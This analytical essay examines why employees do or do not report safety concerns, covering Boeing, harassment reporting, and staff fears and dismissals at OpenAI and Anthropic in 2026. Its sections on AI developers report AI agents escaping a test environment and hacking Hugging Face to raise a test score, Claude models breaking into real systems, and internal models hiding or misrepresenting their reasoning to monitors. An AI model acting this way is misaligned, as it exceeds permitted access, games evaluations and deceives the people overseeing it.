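Boeing is an exception because its management was trying to get more reports. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the company opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up and ran a campaign with the slogan "Seek, Speak & Listen". Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, published the review in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The expert panel drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents, and based its assessment on Reason's five components of a safety culture.

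Many employees did not trust Speak Up, the channel that management was promoting. They doubted that it was anonymous, and the company did not consistently tell people what had happened to their reports. Managers who decided on pay, promotions and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from their own teams. The panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report for fear of retaliation. A campaign that tells people to speak up does not solve these problems with r and q.

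Employees preferred to take problems directly to their managers. That may have felt safer, but the panel could not confirm that managers recorded and resolved these concerns systematically. A count of Speak Up reports would therefore have missed many concerns that staff had raised. Some employees also didn't know which reporting system to use. The model leaves out that kind of obstacle, which could stop a person who was neither afraid nor reassured from reporting.

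Fear was a particular concern among the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who check designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their unit to protect them from interference, and the panel thought this had helped, but managers could still influence their salaries and their ranking for furloughs. Some employees told the panel that after they raised concerns, their leaders treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. The panel did not establish that this was retaliation, but an employee who suspects retaliation may still keep quiet next time.

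The panel observed that Boeing concentrated on "Speak" and gave little or no attention to "Seek" or "Listen". Executives' pay may have emphasized safety less than the slogan did, since product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual incentive award in 2022. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps to encourage all employees to share their views but had "more work to do" (ABC 17 News, *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*). Its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, again urged staff to speak up. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said that it was tracking the completion of each one (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

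The panel gathered broad evidence, but it relied mainly on qualitative methods and did not publish the share of employees who feared retaliation, so nobody can use its findings to estimate r. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which could have made them more guarded. Even so, the Boeing case shows that persuasion has limits whether it is used to discourage reporting or to encourage it. Management could not persuade staff to report while they doubted that reporting was safe or useful.

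### Retaliation, futility and certain harm

Harassment is a clearer test of fear and futility because the target already knows the harm has happened. In the model, p is close to 100%, so reassurance about risk cannot explain the target's silence. Yet only 6% of graduate students and faculty who experience sexual harassment report it, according to the *Astro2020 APC White Paper* (2019), by a committee on the status of women in astronomy. Several respondents to the committee's survey said colleagues had decided not to report because often nothing happened afterwards, and in many cases the perpetrator kept receiving research funds.

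Harassment is harder to report than a technical fault because the target has to describe a personal injury, often by somebody with power over their career, while an engineer can present a test result. The 6% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many engineers would report a dangerous product. It does show that being certain of the harm is not enough to make people report it, so companies that respond to silence only by teaching staff to recognise hazards may not solve the problem.

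Research on retaliation is hard to apply to r because it usually starts with people who have already reported. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* cites earlier studies showing that employees account for a significant share of whistleblower reports and often face retaliation from the organisations they expose. Such studies can miss people who reported without being identified, which would make retaliation look more common than it is. They also leave out everyone who was too afraid to report. Employees' decisions to speak depend on how likely they think retaliation is, and one well-known dismissal may influence that more than years of quiet, fair treatment.

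Keeping a reporter's name secret may not reduce r as much as it seems. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that if an outside auditor investigates a company soon after an employee confidentially reports a problem to them, managers can infer from the timing that somebody reported it. If only a few people knew about the problem, managers can guess who.

The proposed remedy is to make some audits random, so that an audit no longer proves that anyone complained. Suppose managers think there is a 5% chance of a report in any month, and that a report always leads to an audit. If auditors also visit at random in 10% of the months without a report, the chance that a given audit followed a report falls from 100% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 34%. Employees can then plausibly deny having reported, although an auditor who asks very specific questions could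 still expose them.

When reporting becomes safer or more useful, the number of reports should rise even if the underlying problem stays the same. In October 2018, America's National Science Foundation added a condition to its research grants that let it act against harassers. The *Astro2020 APC White Paper*, citing a government audit office, describes an increase in reports and enquiries afterwards. The committee attributed this to more people knowing that the foundation could now act, though wider public attention to harassment at the time may have contributed. A company that protects its engineers better could see the same rise, and an executive who treats every report as a sign of failure might wrongly conclude that the product had become more dangerous.

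## What staff at AI developers believe about the risks

Leaders of today's AI developers often say openly that their main product could be catastrophic, whereas Google's managers told staff in 2018 that Project Maven was small and non-offensive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He still wants Anthropic to build the technology. A chief executive who writes this can't easily tell staff there is nothing to fear, so he has to persuade them to keep working despite their fears.

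Many people at AI developers chose their employer because of its position on risk, whereas a Google engineer in 2018 could object to a drone contract without doubting the rest of the company's work. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote that its mission had been "central to our lives" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). People who join for a mission notice when the company departs from it. But management can also use the mission to argue that they should stay, which Google could not do, because someone who wants to prevent a disaster may see the danger as a reason to remain.

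### The argument for building it anyway

In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety as well. He calls this a "race to the top". The essay was for the public, but a researcher who had just left Anthropic, Jacob Coxon, described colleagues there who reasoned in much the same way. Put to an employee, the argument runs:

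1. Somebody will build extremely powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. If we stop, a less careful developer will lead.
3. A disaster is less likely with a careful developer in the lead.
4. So we should build it, and you should help.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A leading company pushes its rivals to keep up, so it helps cause the pace that it treats as given. Anthropic can reply that it cannot pass laws, and that several other companies would continue if it withdrew alone. That is a good reason to keep going until governments act, but a company that relies on it should also want them to act soon.

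Every company can claim that its rivals are less careful, which weakens the claim. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing regardless of what the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. Fear can also lead people to exaggerate a rival's faults. Coxon said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

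AI developers do differ, and Coxon himself rated Anthropic well above OpenAI, but the size of the difference is less clear. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C in its summer 2026 safety index, and gave both a D+ for existential safety. The index grades policies and governance rather than the models. If the grades are roughly right, the world gains only a little from having Anthropic in the lead.

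Amodei's best defence of the idea that a careful leader helps is in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the chance of disaster depends on which safeguards developers build, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

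A more damaging objection is that racing makes a company less careful, when its care was supposed to justify racing. Anthropic has found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Its staff first said the models seemed to believe the targets were simulated, and later admitted that this claim was too strong. Anthropic can answer that it looked for these incidents and disclosed them. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the company has also promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". But a company that keeps this promise may lose the lead, and its care would then protect fewer people.

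A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose a careful leader would lower the chance of disaster by c percentage points, the company has a chance π of becoming the leader, and its presence makes everyone hurry, which adds s points. Joining the race reduces the danger only if

πc > s

If c is 6 points and π is one half, then s, the amount the company adds by speeding up the race, must be less than 3 points. Nobody knows these numbers. An employee may be quite sure that rivals are careless without knowing whether s is small enough, and the argument as Coxon reports it does not include s.

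Even if Anthropic ought to lead, it doesn't follow that a particular employee should help make its models more capable, since they could check models for faults or work on regulation elsewhere. Coxon also denied that the decision was the company's to make, writing that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". The usual reply is that a worried employee who leaves will be replaced by someone less worried. This argument is fair for those who stay and press for changes, but much weaker for those who say nothing.

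### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*.

In a thread that NDTV quoted, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

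Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Employees who falsify their preferences usually hide doubts from their managers, but Coxon describes managers who hide some of their alarm from the public and share it with colleagues. He named nobody, so outsiders cannot compare what any particular executive said in public and in private. Amodei has published long warnings, though he could still have sounded calmer in them than he does at work.

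Coxon's view of Anthropic was more favourable than the thread suggests. Gonzales reports that in an interview with *WIRED*, Coxon called the company "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said he did not believe it was currently cutting corners on safety. This is consistent with the thread, since Anthropic could be more responsible than OpenAI and still not be responsible enough. Coxon fears future systems that improve themselves, and what companies will do under pressure to build them first, but he does not think today's models threaten civilisation.

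According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but his thread attacked both companies, so it seems unlikely that he meant to raise the value of that equity. A greater limitation is that he saw only part of Anthropic during four months in one research area.

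### Colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). He replied the next day, "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He thought the risk from present models was low.

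Hubinger's figure covers a longer period than Coxon's claim that AI's builders believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". It is a personal estimate, and many serious researchers would give a far lower number, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. It is not eccentric, however, since the typical respondent to a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

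Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". NASA had the opposite pattern before the *Challenger* accident, when managers thought the shuttle far safer than their engineers did. Marks said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

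Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The software blogger paddo (2026) objects in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two men agree about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that slowing down "does not mean halting model training". The disagreement is real, and Amodei stated his side openly. Still, when a chief executive accepts nearly everything a critic says, employees may feel that he has dealt with the objection even though the plan is much the same.

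### Earlier departures

Jan Leike made a more direct accusation about safety culture when he left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticizing OpenAI's priorities, whereas Coxon was mainly worried about a race that could push even a careful company into danger.

Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on safeguards at Anthropic, described the risks only in general terms. In a letter to colleagues before his last day on 9 February 2026, which he republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at the company, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He also praised his colleagues' integrity and kindness.

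Sharma gave no example of a safety decision that went wrong. He said he had written about some of these problems in more detail in internal documents, including one on transparency and accountability, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. His letter is therefore good evidence that a safety researcher felt pressure at Anthropic, but very weak evidence about how that pressure affected the company's models.

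Coxon's post reached more than 100 million views within days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cautions that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. This can also happen inside a company. Several respected colleagues endorsed Coxon within about two days, which would have encouraged people who shared his fears. Anyone at Anthropic who thought those fears exaggerated might have found it harder to say so. Through pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others privately believe, staff can overestimate their colleagues' alarm as well as underestimate it.

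### The Pacing the Frontier petition

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

A week later 1,134 people, nearly all of them employees of leading AI companies, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list of signatories from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google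 and 62 from Meta. OpenAI's number later reached 394, according to Korbak and colleagues.

The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their leaders mostly agreed with them. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing this petition was therefore different from signing the Maven letter, whose signatories wanted the chief executive to cancel a project. The signatures show that several hundred people at each of two companies took the danger seriously, but they are weak evidence of whether those people would oppose management.

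Almost a quarter of the first signatories, 267 people, stayed anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid online abuse from strangers. Others may have feared for their careers, although signing a mild request to the government alongside their own chief scientist seems a very safe form of dissent.

### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

By November some employees had gone further than the petition. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

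Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees who understood the consequences of a release told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

That last complaint is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that senior people worry most. He may have meant senior researchers rather than executives, or only people at Anthropic, while Mills combined sources from more than one company. Employees might also judge executives by their decisions, so that a leader who is privately terrified but approves a launch looks out of touch to anyone who opposed it.

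An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson said Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point about internal models, because the agents that carried it out had not been released. Not releasing a model would therefore address only part of what worries staff.

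Neither reply addresses how many employees have these doubts. People who resign in public, sign petitions or talk to reporters are not a representative sample of their colleagues. Satisfied staff have little reason to contact a journalist, and very frightened ones may not dare to. "Many employees" could mean a majority of the safety researchers or a few dozen people in companies with thousands of staff.

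### Whether Anthropic misled its own staff

Some critics accuse Anthropic's leaders of winning staff over with promises they later dropped. They say Amodei gave employees, recruits and early investors the impression that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and would release a model only after a rival had released one as good. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Some employees reply that holding back was the company's strategy for a time and never an explicit commitment.

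The evidence for the promise is mostly people's recollections of private conversations, so a misunderstanding is possible. Changing strategy would not be deceit, especially after competitors had moved ahead. But if leaders knew that people had joined because of the old strategy and let them go on believing it was still in place, they withheld a fact that could have changed a reasonable person's decision to stay.

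Critics also point to written commitments. Anthropic had said it would act as though AI might prove very hard to control until it had enough evidence to the contrary. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that the company would be unable to control the technology. The Next Web reported that in February 2026 the company abandoned a commitment to act alone under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Management can reply that a promise to stop alone protects nobody if others continue, and that Amodei did sound the alarm in September when he called for slower progress. It is harder to establish from outside whether staff heard about the earlier changes promptly and plainly.

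Employees have also described meetings and internal channels in which colleagues asked Amodei difficult questions and he gave answers they found compelling. This is much better than the evasive answers Google's staff got about Maven. The critics reply that a persuasive answer can reassure people without committing the company to anything. Both views may be right, and employees could tell whether an answer was a commitment by checking if it included a condition under which the company would stop.

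The claim that staff were misled is weakest when applied to the dangers of AI. Coxon, who had every reason to say so if Anthropic's staff misunderstood the stakes, said they understood them well. If they were misled, it was about how their employer would behave.

### Afraid, but still building

Internal persuasion at AI developers may be weak. Staff contradict the idea that their product is safe, in public and under their own names, and Hubinger did so while running a team at the company concerned. Another possibility is that management only needed staff to keep working, whether or not they felt safe, and most of the people who have described the danger are still working.

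The second reading fits Anthropic better. Coxon and Hubinger hold similar views of the risk but came to opposite conclusions about whether to stay, so belief in the danger evidently doesn't separate those who leave from those who stay. But that doesn't prove that a campaign persuaded anyone to stay. Many employees probably accepted the race argument before they applied, and others may stay for the pay, the research or their colleagues. It is less clear which reading fits OpenAI, since Coxon thought many people there had not absorbed the danger, and some of Mills's sources reject the race argument and want training to stop.

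The race argument could also reduce risk reports without making anyone feel safer. In the earlier model, the expected loss from retaliation was 2 units and the reporting threshold was 2 / 20, or 10%. If an engineer comes to believe that a report will delay the launch and that the delay will help a reckless rival, this adds 1 unit to the expected loss, and the threshold rises to 3 / 20, or 15%. An engineer who puts the chance of harm at 12% would have reported the fault before but now stays quiet, even though their estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

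The same argument can also have the opposite effect. Anthropic's claim to lead rests on being more careful than its rivals, so an employee who believes it has a strong reason to report any fault that managers might otherwise miss. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what happens to the reports. An engineer who sees a launch delayed because somebody raised a doubt can see being careful and being first as compatible, but if the launch goes ahead anyway because a competitor is close, the engineer learns that being first takes priority.

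## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 and earlier exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to say anything negative about the company. The agreement also forbade departing employees to mention that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the stake in the company they had already earned.

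Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. According to The Decoder, he said this meant giving up equity that made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still could not speak freely, because the confidentiality agreements he had signed when he joined still applied. Confidentiality agreements protect a company's secrets, whereas a non-disparagement clause also covers opinions and facts that are already public.

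The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, the company had released most former employees from the promise. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, but people who received the agreement could not have known that OpenAI would never carry out the threat.

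### How the clause suppressed reports

In the earlier model of reporting, an employee with a 10% chance of losing 20 units to retaliation reported a fault if they thought the chance of harm was above 10%. If a former employee is certain to lose equity worth 20 units by reporting it, the threshold becomes (1 × 20) / (0.2 × 100), or 100%, so they would stay quiet however likely the harm was. Even if they thought OpenAI had only a 50% chance of enforcing the clause, the threshold would be 50%.

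Former employees should be among the best sources of warnings, since they know the company and no longer have a promotion to lose. The clause gave OpenAI new leverage over them as they left. It may also have weakened reports from people who stayed. Managers have less reason to act on an internal warning if they know the employee would lose too much by repeating it outside, and employees who realise this will expect less from reporting.

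The clause did more damage because it was secret. When someone left without criticizing the company, colleagues could reasonably conclude that the person had no serious complaint. Silence that OpenAI had obtained by threatening people's equity therefore looked like approval, and pluralistic ignorance begins with this kind of misreading.

Many companies use non-disparagement clauses, usually in exchange for extra severance pay, and they have a fair interest in stopping former employees from spreading falsehoods. OpenAI's clause was harsher because departing employees could lose something they had already earned.

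### The "right to warn" letter and the complaint to the regulator

On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI developers to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

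Their last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then publish secrets. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* questioned the urgency, observing that over the previous year the harms of language models had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". The events of 2026 have weakened that objection, though it was reasonable at the time.

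In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements made employees waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. American securities rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the commission. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

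The complaint raised a more serious problem than lost equity, since a regulator cannot investigate problems that no one is allowed to report to it. But the commission deals with securities law, so an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous would have to show that the company had misled investors or broken some other securities rule, and a company can build a dangerous model without doing either.

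### Earlier disputed dismissals

OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers in April 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman five months earlier.

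Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He thought this was normal at OpenAI. He also said the company told him it had dismissed him instead of giving him a warning because of a memo about poor security that he had shared with board members. OpenAI has denied that it dismissed him for raising security concerns.

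In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

Each of these dismissals may have been justified. But an employee who hears about them knows only that someone objected to a company decision, that the company removed that person for an apparently unrelated reason, and that the person disputed that reason. Several such stories can make people think retaliation is more likely, even if all the company's explanations are true.

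### The Hugging Face investigation

The dismissals of October 2026 followed an unusually open investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let two outside organisations examine its internal records: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR published a detailed report in late August. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that the investigators called their own work "brief" and that many people in the field wanted outside evaluators to have more access.

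Two of the three people OpenAI later dismissed had worked on the investigation. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at the company, so his job was to answer METR's questions, as an outside organization, about one of the most embarrassing events in OpenAI's history. The other, Mikita Balesni, was also trying to get AI developers to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or software can check it for signs of trouble, but some new designs could make that reasoning harder to read or less informative.

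The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition popularized.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information published an article, based on leaked information, about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it had raised. The leak gave OpenAI a reason to examine who was talking to outsiders, but the company has not said publicly that the leak prompted its investigation of the three.

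### The dispute from 1 to 9 October

On Thursday 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company told the newspaper that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken "the trust essential to our work". The first version of the article did not name them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that a later version identified all three using anonymous sources.

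The three sent a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. On Wednesday 7 October, a research leader sent staff a memo about the dismissals. The memo responded to the letter's recommendations, so OpenAI had evidently received the letter by then. Korbak and colleagues published the letter on Thursday, and each also posted an individual account.

On Friday OpenAI replied publicly that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). It denied that safety concerns or speaking out had played any part in the dismissals, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

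| | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | Employee's explanation | Not disclosed by mid-October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that the company was still developing | Which communications broke which rule |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from materials and kept his managers informed | What he shared, who received it and whether anyone had approved it |
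| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes | Whether OpenAI accuses her of anything more |

The reasons in the table come only from the employees, and OpenAI has not confirmed any of them. Korbak said he was told his reason in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He received no details and nothing in writing. OpenAI told NPR that each employee had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

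### What the record cannot settle

Both sides could be describing the same conduct. Suppose a METR evaluator asks why an agent's activity went unnoticed, and an engineer answers by describing an unreleased monitoring system. The engineer has answered a question that the company invited METR to ask, but a company lawyer may see an unauthorised disclosure of a security weakness. If the rules for the investigation were still changing that week, each could sincerely believe the other was wrong.

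Parts of the employees' own accounts are consistent with OpenAI's explanation. Wang accepts that she opened a sensitive message. Balesni says he shared materials after removing sensitive details, but outsiders have not seen the documents and cannot judge whether he removed enough. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which could mean that it thought he said too much rather than that he should not have spoken to METR at all.

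OpenAI also agrees with much of what the three believe. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that the ability to monitor models' written reasoning is fragile and getting worse. All three had posted in September about pacing or other safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), but hundreds of their colleagues had signed a petition on the same subject, so the posts alone are weak evidence of a motive for the dismissals.

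The employees' suspicion is still reasonable. If Korbak is right about the reason he heard, OpenAI dismissed him over contact it had assigned him to handle, a month after METR had published its findings. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and predicted that the company would not put specific concerns in writing. OpenAI did not tell TechCrunch which policies the three had allegedly broken. If it had caught any of them passing secrets to outsiders, it could have described the kind of conduct without revealing the secrets.

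Companies have ordinary reasons for saying little about a dismissal. Describing what leaked can make a leak worse, employers generally avoid publishing former employees' disciplinary records, and a detailed accusation could lead to a defamation case. These reasons explain OpenAI's public silence much better than they explain its alleged failure to give the three employees any details.

A few documents would resolve most of the dispute: the rules in force at the time, Korbak's messages to METR, the materials Balesni shared and the access records for the executive's inbox. Evidence of whether managers had punished others for similar conduct would also be important, since a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively. OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence. METR could say what it received, but it declined to comment on the dismissals.

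The Aschenbrenner case affects both sides' arguments. The three say they followed working norms that changed without warning, but OpenAI had already dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for sharing a document with outside experts, and he too said he had removed the sensitive parts. Anyone at the company who remembered the case knew that such sharing was risky. OpenAI had more than two years after that dispute to write down what employees could share with outside safety researchers. It says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say that those for the Hugging Face investigation were still "being developed in real time".

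### What OpenAI told its staff

The memo of 7 October was the main example of internal persuasion that became public. In the passages that OpenAI gave to journalists, the research leader praised the three for their contributions to safety, said the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, and told staff that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". A respected researcher is probably more convincing than a lawyer or a human resources manager, because colleagues may assume that a researcher would have objected to a bad decision.

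The memo may well have been sincere, but the fear it addressed was only part of the problem. An employee who knew that Korbak had been METR's contact would want to know whether it was still safe to answer METR's questions. The published passages do not answer this, because they contain a denial about OpenAI's motive but no description of the conduct that led to the dismissals.

OpenAI's statements became more severe but no more specific. On 1 October it referred to mishandled information. A week later its spokesperson told TechCrunch about a "pattern of misconduct", and on 9 October the company alleged a breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. By then, staff who followed the news knew that OpenAI considered the offence very serious, but not what it was. By contrast, Google's head of security had named the offence in his memo about the 2024 sit-ins.

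The available evidence does not show that the memo was misleading, because the missing facts might have strengthened OpenAI's case. For example, if investigators had found that somebody sold secrets, colleagues would have felt much safer knowing that.

Rumours supplied some of the missing explanation. Korbak and colleagues describe three:

- They had leaked the story about less monitorable models to The Information. They deny this and say the article damaged their own work on limits between companies.
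- They had told the press about their dismissals. They deny this too.
- They had something to do with a shared board-level memo. They say that OpenAI never raised this with them and that they believe it rests on "a mistaken assumption".

Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were "being told vague rumors internally to discredit us", but she did not say who was spreading them. Managers may have started the rumors, or staff may have pieced them together on their own from the few facts they had. The leak to The Information was recent, the three worked on the subject of the article, and OpenAI had announced that the three mishandled information.

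Rumours may frighten people more than a true account would. If the three had forwarded a confidential board document against a direct order, few of their colleagues would worry that they had done the same. But a researcher who has heard only that the three talked too much to outsiders may remember having similar conversations.

### Why unclear rules silence people

Unclear rules are especially dangerous for people whose jobs involve constant contact with outsiders, because small risks add up. Suppose a researcher has 50 conversations a year with an outside evaluator and thinks each one carries an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule that nobody has spelled out. By that estimate, the researcher has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of committing at least one offence during the year that could end their career.

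Most people would respond by talking less. They could not easily cancel the formal meetings, so they would probably give up the informal calls and quick messages, where people are often most candid. They might also have a lawyer review every answer first. An investigation can still continue, but it will be slower and outsiders will learn less from it.

This effect is the same size whether or not OpenAI treated the three fairly, because employees respond to the risk they perceive. A justified dismissal that nobody explains looks the same to them as an unjust one. In Reason's example of the two technicians, explaining why only the reckless one deserved punishment would reassure every careful technician in the hangar.

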